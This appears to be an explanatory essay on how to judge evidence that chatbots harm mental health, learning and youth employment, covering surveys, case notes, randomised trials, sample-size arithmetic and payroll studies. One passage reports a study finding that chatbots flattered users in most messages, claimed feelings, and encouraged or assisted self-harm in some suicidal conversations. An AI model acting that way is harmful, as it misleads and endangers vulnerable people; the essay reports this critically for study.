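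A doctor is more likely to mention a chatbot that agreed with a patient's delusions than one that helped him write a job application. The Danish notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Suppose these were separate patients, and that doctors recorded 5% of harmful uses but only 0.5% of the others. The 38 harmful cases in the notes would then represent 760 actual cases, and the 52 others would represent 10,400. Harmful cases would be only about 7% of the actual total, even though they would make up 42% of the cases in the notes.

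Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg" in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. In this example he would be right, since there would be 20 times as many harmful cases as the notes record. But the risk per user estimated from the notes would also be far too high.

The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time. Østergaard thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of the technology, and patients were probably also using it more.

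He still argues, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is reasonable as advice to patients, because a doctor can recommend caution on weaker evidence than is needed to establish a cause. But others have made stronger claims based on the study. Fortune (2026) wrote that chatbots "may lead to" worse symptoms, while the automated note in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) states that their use has "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides.

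Even a detailed case history may not separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors attributed the psychosis mainly to drugs and thought the chatbot was one of several influences on the patient's behaviour and treatment. A search of the notes for "ChatGPT" could easily pick up such a patient as a case of potential harm.

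### How a harmless app can have lonelier users

Surveys avoid the problem of selective notes by asking everyone the same questions. The polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 15,925 in all according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). Gault (2026) writes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

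The researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. In their survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely, and some of them may also talk to a chatbot because they are lonely.

This alone could produce the result. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 are lonely. Among the lonely people, 40% use a companion app, compared with 20% of the others, and the app has no effect on anyone.

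| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the app | 120 | 140 | 260 | 46% |
| Don't use the app | 180 | 560 | 740 | 24% |

The app caused none of its users' loneliness, although users are 1.9 times as likely to be lonely as non-users. Treating that ratio as a causal relative risk would give an attributable fraction of 47% and wrongly attribute the loneliness of 57 people to the app.

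The app could even be helping. If it relieved the loneliness of a quarter of its lonely users, 90 of the 260 users would still be lonely. That is 35%, compared with 24% of non-users, so the app would still look harmful in a survey.

### Depression, psychosis and heavy use

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on depression. The researchers questioned 20,847 American adults online in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27, where 10 or more means at least moderate depression.

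People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether they lived in a city. Both differences are small, at most about a sixth of the usual spread in scores. Scores didn't keep rising with heavier use, although one might expect them to if AI were causing the symptoms. The two estimates are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence against a causal effect.

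Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Odds ratios overstate relative risk when an outcome is common. About 26% of people who used AI less than daily were at least moderately depressed, and 29% higher odds would raise that to about 31%, a relative risk of 1.2. If the whole association were causal, daily use would account for about 2% of all cases in the survey.

The association was largest at ages 45 to 64 and was not statistically significant at ages 18 to 24. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that the association was particularly strong among younger users.

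Perlis and colleagues write that their results are equally consistent with AI causing depression, depression leading people to AI, or neither. They had no information on earlier psychiatric diagnoses. They also did not adjust for other possible confounders, such as loneliness, poor sleep and job loss.

The researchers checked whether social media use explained the result and found that it didn't. But the check may be weak. They found no correlation between how often people used AI and how often they used social media, which is odd because young people tend to use both more. Only a fifth of participants reported using social media daily, which also seems very low. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that AI might be affecting a different set of people. Alternatively, the survey may have measured social media use badly, in which case adjusting for it would remove little confounding.

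Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, studied psychosis, a rarer and more serious problem. They surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed 952 of them. A screening questionnaire put 267 of the 952 (28%) at elevated risk of psychosis, though a clinician would have to examine them to confirm the risk.

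The elevated-risk group was no more likely to have tried generative AI. But among the 846 people who had tried it, those at elevated risk used it more heavily and more personally:

| | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Usually spend over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (could be chance) |
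| See AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 |
| See AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 |

These odds ratios are not adjusted for anything, not even income or sex. They are also about the same size as the odds ratio of 2.67 in the imaginary companion app survey, so a moderate tendency for troubled people to use chatbots more could account for them.

In Buck and Maheux's survey, a quarter of the group at elevated risk of psychosis agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of the low-risk group. The screening questionnaire asks about symptoms of psychosis, so people who score highly on it will tend to agree with paranoid statements about almost anything. This result and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent both show that vulnerable people bring their troubles to chatbots. Buck and Maheux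 say their data don't show whether the conversations do harm or good.

The early signs of an illness can also be mistaken for its cause. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and compulsive use among the less obvious harms of chatbots, and says they may come before a crisis. But someone who is becoming manic often sleeps less and talks more even without a chatbot. If he spends those nights talking to ChatGPT and is in hospital two weeks later, the illness caused his heavy use, even though the use came before the hospital stay.

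Some common causes are hard to see. The Rithm Project's research on young people, which KRDO reported, suggests that feeling like a burden to others, rather than isolation itself, drives risky use of AI. One 24-year-old went back to AI after realising that people had tired of his complaints. Feeling like a burden is also a known risk factor for suicidal thoughts. A survey that adjusted only for number of friends would miss this feeling.

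### The conversations of people who were already harmed

Surveys of how often people use AI reveal little about what happens in their conversations. Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

The researchers collected chat logs from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, using a survey advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report emotional harm from AI. Journalists also referred some participants whose cases they had investigated. The researchers then left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

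So the fact that all 19 people had delusional conversations reflects how the researchers chose them, and can't show how common such conversations are.

The study is still useful because it documents serious chatbot failures, whatever their effect on users. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or endorsed their ideas. In 21% of messages, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or was conscious. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

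To learn which of these features are dangerous, researchers would again need to compare these logs with logs from similar users who weren't harmed. If chatbots flattered those users just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 were harmed, though it might still harm people who are already vulnerable.

Moore and colleagues also found that, within the same logs, conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They allow that a chatbot's declarations of love may keep people talking, and that people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to invite such declarations.

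### Measuring the same people again

Following people over time helps to separate these explanations, but only if researchers compare people who started out alike. If half of the lonely people in the imaginary companion app example recover over the next year and a tenth of the others become lonely, whether or not they use the app, loneliness falls from 46% to 28% among users but only from 24% to 20% among non-users. The app looks helpful even though it has no effect, because more of its users were lonely to begin with and could recover. Comparing users and non-users who were lonely at the start avoids this error, since half of each group recovers.

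Perlis's team attempted a fair comparison of this kind in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). An emulated trial uses observational data to imitate a randomised one. Researchers group people by their use at the start, adjust for differences between the groups, and compare their later outcomes. This one used three waves of the same survey series, from June 2024 to January 2025. The change in depression score was 0.18 points lower among people who used AI several times a week or more than among other people (95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher).

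This is evidence against a large average effect. The interval excludes an increase of 1.08 points, which is the difference the team's other survey found between daily users and people who never used AI. The two studies defined heavy use differently, however. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports that Perlis and colleagues conclude the earlier findings may have come from confounding.

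The study could have missed harm in two ways. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first round returned for a later one. If people who became badly depressed were less likely to return, the study would understate any harm. Many of the frequent users had presumably been using AI for months before the first questionnaire. If AI had already made some of them depressed, and their depression did not get worse afterward, the study would record no change.

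As with farmers' incomes, an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If AI raised the scores of 1% of frequent users by 10 points and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by only 0.1, well within the study's margin of error. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out substantial effects in a very small group. The study therefore has little bearing on whether chatbots can cause delusions.

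The evidence on loneliness over time points the other way. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that chatbots did not make people less lonely, and its headline says they make people lonelier.

The researchers also tracked major life events. Without that record, if someone divorced between two questionnaires, became lonelier and turned to a chatbot, the chatbot could appear to have caused the loneliness. A list of major events would probably miss gradual causes of loneliness, such as friends who slowly stop calling. Randomised trials avoid the problem by assigning people to use a chatbot or not.

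National trends are much weaker evidence. The polling company YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while people were using chatbots in increasingly personal ways. About 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. If doing so raised their risk of loneliness by 5 percentage points, the national figure would rise by only 0.75 points, and a 10-point fall for other reasons would hide it.

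### Outcomes that chatbots could not affect

Researchers can also test for confounding with a *negative control*, an outcome that chatbots can't have caused. If that outcome is also more common among chatbot users, something other than chatbots must explain at least that difference.

Depression in 2021 would be a good check for confounding, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Suppose people who use chatbots daily in 2026 have a relative risk of 1.2 for depression that year. If their relative risk was also 1.2 in 2021, there would be little reason to blame chatbots. If it was 1.05 in 2021, removing confounding of that strength would leave a relative risk of about 1.2/1.05, or 1.14. This correction is rough, because it misses confounders that arose later, such as losing a job in 2025.

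None of the studies above included such an outcome, but Buck and Maheux's survey allows a similar check. Using AI to automate tedious tasks seems unlikely to cause symptoms of psychosis, yet people who did so more often had somewhat higher psychosis-risk scores, with a correlation of 0.15. A common cause, or a habit of choosing high numbers on questionnaires, may explain some of that correlation. The same factors may explain part of the 0.33 correlation for emotional support. The rest could still arise because distressed people look to AI for support.

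In Perlis and colleagues' first survey, personal use of AI was associated with depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This suggests that answering habits aren't the whole explanation, since they should produce the association for work use too. However, people who use AI for work usually have jobs, and employed people tend to be less depressed, which could hide an association between work use and depressive symptoms.

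Researchers could also search the Danish notes for Google, television or TikTok and count the potentially harmful cases in the same way. The Aarhus team adapted its method from studies of how the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected psychiatric patients, whose symptoms can incorporate whatever is happening around them. If delusions involving television were just as common relative to use, the 11 involving chatbots would be less surprising.

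### Asking every patient and linking the logs

Clinics could fix the problem of selective notes by asking every patient about chatbots at the first appointment, before anyone knows how the illness will develop. The German study *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* directly asked people seeking psychotherapy at a university hospital's outpatient clinic about their chatbot use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes topics for such questions, including why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their daily lives.

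*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. Asking every patient about chatbot use would still give researchers a denominator. They could also follow users and non-users over time to see who got worse, which a survey at a single appointment can't show.

The most informative study would link people's chatbot logs to their health records. The linked records would show who was ill before they started using a chatbot and who became ill later, including people who never blamed the chatbot. Denmark would be a good place for this study because its national health registers cover the whole population.

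Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 1% of non-users need hospital treatment for mental illness each year, and using a chatbot raises that risk to 1.1%. Researchers would need about 160,000 users and as many comparable non-users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers who send in their logs one at a time, as in Moore and colleagues' study, could not provide that many, so AI companies would have to cooperate.

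Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers. These records would help identify dangerous features, but researchers can't link fully anonymous logs to anyone's hospital records. To do that, they would need users' consent and a secure way to match the two. People who agreed might differ from those who refused, but in a country with national registers, researchers could estimate the difference by comparing the volunteers' rates of mental illness with everyone else's.

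## Randomised trials of AI use

A survey can't easily show whether chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may choose to use them. In a randomised trial, the researchers decide who uses the chatbot by something like a coin toss. Someone who is lonely, out of work or sleeping badly is then equally likely to land in either group, and the same is true of confounders that nobody thought to measure. Randomisation also rules out reverse causation, because how a person feels can't affect a coin toss.

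In the imaginary survey of 1,000 people, app users were much more likely to be lonely than non-users, although the app had no effect. If researchers had assigned the app to 500 of those people at random, about 30% of each group would have been lonely. The two groups would typically have differed by about 3 percentage points by chance, which the confidence interval allows for.

### When people ignore their assignment

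If 60% of the people assigned the app use it and 10% of the control group install it anyway, comparing users with non-users would reintroduce selection bias, because people who follow instructions may differ from those who don't. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone assigned the app with everyone in the control group, whether or not they used it. This *intention-to-treat* analysis measures the effect of offering the app rather than of using it.

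The effect of using it is then

difference between the groups / difference in the share who use it

If 35% of the group offered the app and 30% of the control group end up lonely, the offer raised loneliness by 5 percentage points. The offer also raised app use from 10% to 60%, so half of the people used the app because of it. Among them, using the app raised loneliness by 5/0.5 = 10 points, assuming that the offer affects people only by getting them to use the app. The result excludes the 10% who would have used the app without the offer, and they may be the heaviest users.

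### The MIT–OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They analysed data from 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to discuss a set personal topic every day, a set impersonal topic, or anything at all, which made nine groups.

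| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence on the chatbot (scale of 1 to 5) | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Engaging voice rather than text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal topics rather than free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but those for loneliness are tiny. The standard deviation of loneliness at the start was 0.77, so 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

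Every group in the trial used a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and participants socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They can therefore compare different ways of using ChatGPT, but can't compare using it with going without it.

In the most worrying result, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but not for events during the four weeks, such as a break-up, that could increase both loneliness and use. They correctly write in their abstract that use "correlated" with loneliness, but in one heading they write that it "impacts" loneliness.

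The results for voice have a less obvious problem. Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent, but the type of chatbot itself affected how long people talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so six minutes was fairly heavy use in the text group but typical in the engaging-voice group. If lonelier people talk for longer, comparing people with equal use makes the voice look better than it is. If the standard deviation of daily use was 2.5 minutes, the extra 1.8 minutes would go with about 0.02 points more loneliness, which would cancel most of the engaging voice's 0.03-point advantage.

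The analysis omits 1,558 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Fang and colleagues excluded people who skipped three days in a row, sent few messages or used the wrong kind of chatbot, so this is not an intention-to-treat analysis. If one version upset some people and they quit, the results would not include the harm to them.

Participants also used the chatbot very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Participants' mean age was 40. The trial therefore gives little information about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

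### Trials that included people without a chatbot

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or, as a comparison group, to play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), they found no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with others, but the researchers did not assign that perception, so it may not have caused the difference. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial is evidence against a large average effect but not against a small one.

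In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several institutions were assigned either to use Flourish, an AI well-being app, or to a control group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but significantly faster in the app group in an intention-to-treat analysis. Without a control group, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the app. The researchers suspect the app helped partly by prompting students to interact with other people, for example by expressing gratitude. An app built to keep users talking to it might have the opposite effect.

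### AI tutors in three settings

Trials of AI tutors measure learning rather than mental health, but several are far larger, and they show how much results depend on the setting.

The largest gain of the three came from a trial by Google and its partner Fab AI, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). In 24 of 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. An outside firm scored the tests without knowing which students were in the Gemini classrooms. Those students gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

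Google and Fab AI also estimate that 12 hours of use raised scores by 0.38. About 69% of students reached 12 hours, and 0.26/0.69 is close to 0.38. But this calculation assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. The same report estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, and at that rate 12 hours would add only 0.19. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much a few hours of use raises scores, and the trial didn't randomise hours.

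The Gemini lessons also included pair work and teacher-led class discussions. Google and Fab AI say the programme was "not a technological fix". Students who were already good at maths gained the most.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students assigned to the programme used Khan Academy, a website for practising maths, with its AI tutor during daily remedial sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but they seldom used it, so the trial can't show what frequent use would do.

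In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers to "anchor on" 0.14, the implied gain from a full year of active participation. That figure is reasonable for a parent whose child will certainly practise. A school deciding whether to adopt the programme should expect something closer to 0.06 to 0.08, because some students won't take part actively.

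The third trial, at the University of Maryland, pointed to harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned some of 30 instructors, whose courses had 2,379 students, to add a chatbot. Where both groups taught the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 lower. Across all courses, the grade gap was 0.29, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

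In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Bartanen (2026) finds this hard to believe, because only about 15% of students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the chatbot harmed only its users, their grades must have fallen by 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. That drop would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is far too large an effect for one or two sessions.

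So either assignment to the chatbot group affected students who never opened the chatbot, or the two sets of instructors differed by chance. The first is possible because, for example, students might take the university's chatbot as permission to use ordinary ChatGPT. But chance is a serious worry with only 30 instructors. Each taught about 80 students, so a few hard markers in the chatbot group could lower hundreds of students' grades. An outside test like the one in Sierra Leone would have avoided differences in marking.

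Few instructors had switched the Maryland chatbot from giving answers to guiding students towards them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and maths classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and their students learned more. Because results vary this much, a trial of one chatbot is weak evidence about another that people use differently.

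### How many people a trial of suicide would need

None of the loneliness trials could have detected a rise in suicide. At the American rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, one would expect about one suicide in every 95 four-week trials of 981 people.

Suppose researchers assign people to use a chatbot or not for a year, and using it raises the suicide rate by 20%, from 14 to 16.8 per 100,000. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard, each group needs about

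7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. Here that is

7.84 × 0.000308 / 0.000028² ≈ 3.1 million

so the trial would need about 6.2 million people. It would expect roughly 430 suicides in one group and 520 in the other. A four-week trial would need 13 times as many people, or about 80 million.

Even this assumes everybody follows the assignment. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other used a chatbot, the year-long trial would need about 25 million people. People often don't use what researchers give them. In two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the primary-school pupils assigned to use an AI reading platform on their own never did, although they had set times for it.

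More common outcomes are much easier to study:

| Yearly rate without the chatbot | People needed in each group to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|
| 14 in 100,000 | 3.1 million |
| 180 in 100,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 43,000 |
| 5 in 100 | 8,100 |

The second row uses the earlier illustrative suicide rate for people who tell ChatGPT they are planning suicide. Enrolling only these people would make a trial about 13 times smaller, but no ethics committee should let researchers assign them to a chatbot that might make them worse. Researchers could more easily justify comparing two sets of safeguards when they have good reason to think both are safe. They could also study a more common outcome, such as suicidal thoughts, though a chatbot might affect thoughts and deaths differently.

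A long trial can also outlast the product. During the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so the result reflects a mixture of the two. The trial of ChatGPT and loneliness used GPT-4o, and GPT-5 came out less than five months after the paper. *StudentBench* (2026) addresses this by randomly assigning students among AI tutors and adding new models as they become available. This works well for measuring test scores after some tutoring, but a harm that takes a year to develop would still show up too late.

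### Randomising whole schools or towns

Technology can also harm people who don't use it. In one randomised trial described by FutureEd, giving teachers an AI assistant made their students less motivated to learn. It also lowered final exam scores among students whose teachers were already weaker. A trial that compared students in the same class would have missed these effects, because the students all had the same teacher.

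Suppose half of the pupils in a school get a companion app. Loneliness rises by 4 percentage points among them because they spend less time with friends, and by 2 points among the classmates they neglect. A trial comparing the two groups within the school would show an effect of only 2 points. Comparing the whole school with similar schools without the app would show the average rise of 3 points.

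In *cluster randomisation*, researchers therefore assign whole classes, schools or towns. But people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra person adds less information. The Sierra Leone trial enrolled 1,763 students, but its confidence interval is about as wide as that of a trial that assigned 300 students individually. Because it assigned classes within schools, it could also miss effects that spread between classes.

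Researchers would need around 185 towns of 50,000 people to detect a 20% rise in suicide within a year, if suicide rates already vary between towns by about a quarter. That rise is in the whole town's rate, so if only some residents used the chatbot, it would have to raise their risk by more than 20%. A health service could run such a trial by launching its own chatbot in randomly chosen towns first. A trial of ChatGPT would be much harder, because people in every town can already use it.

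### Holding back a new version

A company can run a much larger trial by releasing a new version to most users while keeping a random group, called a *holdback group*, on the old one. This requires no recruitment, and both groups use the chatbot as they normally would. Both also include heavy users, who rarely appear in other trials.

The University of Maryland did something similar on a small scale. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university planned to give its chatbot to all 40,000 students, but the provost asked for a study first, so only 15 of 30 instructors got it. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October 2026.

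ChatGPT has enough users to study even suicide this way. If OpenAI kept a random 5% of its roughly 68 million weekly American users on an old version, the holdback group would have 3.4 million people. Comparing their suicide rate with everyone else's over a year would probably detect a difference of about 13%. If the next version ended the comparison after three months, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 26%.

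OpenAI would need more than its own records to count deaths in a randomised trial. Those records would show only that a user had stopped logging in, which could also mean that he had lost interest or switched to Gemini. Someone would have to match users to death records, with their consent or under a law that allowed it. The company would also have to give urgent safety fixes to both groups, since it could hardly justify leaving some users with a fault it knew to be dangerous.

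A trial with a holdback group compares two versions, so it would show no difference if both raised the risk of suicide by 20%. A company could learn more by holding back a single feature. For example, lawyers suing OpenAI claim that ChatGPT's memory makes users dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI could test this by switching memory off for a random group of users. Such a trial would need thousands of users rather than millions, because dependence is far more common than suicide and would show up in logs and surveys.

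## Comparing workers more and less exposed to AI

Incident databases hardly record young people who miss out on jobs because of AI, but national figures reported by ProMarket show that US job openings have fallen by more than 30% since late 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but interest rates had started rising that March, and comparing the country before and after these changes can't separate their effects.

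Nobody can randomly assign AI to half of the labour market. Economists instead compare jobs that AI could change a lot with jobs that it could hardly change, before and after ChatGPT. Anything that affects both kinds of job equally then cancels out. This *difference-in-differences* estimate is

(exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The best-known example uses American payroll records. Count employment in each group as 100 in November 2022. By June 2026, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen to about 89 in the more exposed occupations and risen to about 110 in the less exposed ones. The estimate is

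(89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −11 − 10 = −21

If the more exposed group had kept pace with the less exposed group, it would have reached 110. It fell short by 21, or 19% of 110, the figure in most headlines.

The 19% is the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without it, an assumption called *parallel trends*. If office hiring was due for a slump and the exposed group would have dropped to 95 anyway, AI would account for only 6 of the 21 points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the groups moved together before it arrived and test other possible causes one at a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize their results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) and write that these are "not causal estimates of the effect of AI".

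### How an occupation gets an exposure score

Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their main exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, ½ if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1 and two scoring ½, gets (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by score and treated the top two as more exposed and the other three as less exposed.

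Receptionists and bank tellers score high for exposure to AI, while lawyers and family therapists score fairly low. The score reflects what AI could do, so a receptionist counts as exposed even if her employer has never bought any AI. Counting such workers as exposed probably makes a real effect look smaller. Confounding is a bigger worry, because other changes affect the same occupations. Online banking, for example, was replacing tellers long before ChatGPT.

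Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other scores. Each time, young people's employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed. The result therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4's ratings. But most of the scores rate similar office work as highly exposed, so their agreement does little to rule out another cause that affected office work.

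The choice of score matters more when a score distinguishes between ways of using AI. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its Claude chatbot, and whether they hand the task over ("automative" use) or get help while doing it themselves ("augmentative" use). Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automative use. Augmentative use had no clear relationship with their employment. The link with automative use was weaker among older workers.

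Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the gap, and high interest rates don't obviously explain it. But outsourcing might, because routine written work that is easy to give to a chatbot may also be easy to give to a contractor abroad.

The number of jobs counted as exposed also varies by score, so a headline about "AI-exposed jobs" can refer to very different shares of the workforce. IE University cites a worldwide index from the International Labour Organization in which 24% of workers have jobs with some exposure. In the American payroll data, 57% of the young workers were in the two most exposed groups.

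### What the payroll records can show

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its payroll records to follow the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. In a sample this large, they can track 23-year-olds in customer service, of whom an ordinary survey would include only a handful.

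In a second comparison, employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. If companies had needed less office work of every kind, employment of these workers should have fallen too. Young workers left exposed jobs no more often than before, so the gap among them came from weaker hiring.

A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, whereas a 23-year-old warehouse worker may have started at 18. If every employer stopped recruiting, the number of young people would shrink faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which suggests that a hiring slowdown explains at most part of the difference.

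Another possibility is that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling firms. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used fixed effects to compare more and less exposed jobs at the same employer in the same month. If a bank stops hiring because it is making fewer loans, its tellers and security guards are both affected, so the bank's troubles largely cancel out of the comparison. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* led with this comparison and reported a 16% relative decline.

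The 19% in the August 2026 version is the raw gap, with no adjustment for firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer it because it needs no modelling choices. After they improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores, the within-firm estimates still pointed to a decline but varied more with the details of the method. The 19% should be compared with the raw gap of 15% in July 2025, not with the 16%, so the gap has widened by 4 points in eleven months.

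The payroll sample also differs from the national workforce. It contains few very small firms, and some young people may have found exposed jobs at start-ups outside it. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the relative fall was only 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the survey estimate runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so it is compatible with no effect.

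In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources give similar figures, 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, and some of that difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP figures may therefore be about right for white-collar industries, but the 19% can't be generalized to all young Americans.

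Government employment records show a larger effect than the survey does. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) sorted combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker describes the fall in hiring as immediate, which slightly weakens the AI explanation, since few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but interest rates were also still rising, which may have reduced hiring too.

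Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared states by how much people there use Claude. Employment among the most exposed young workers fell most in the states with the heaviest use, by about 19%. Like the Indian state figures on suicide, this comparison can't show whether the workers affected were the ones whose employers used AI. The states with the heaviest use may also have large technology industries, which had other reasons to cut back.

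### Trends before ChatGPT

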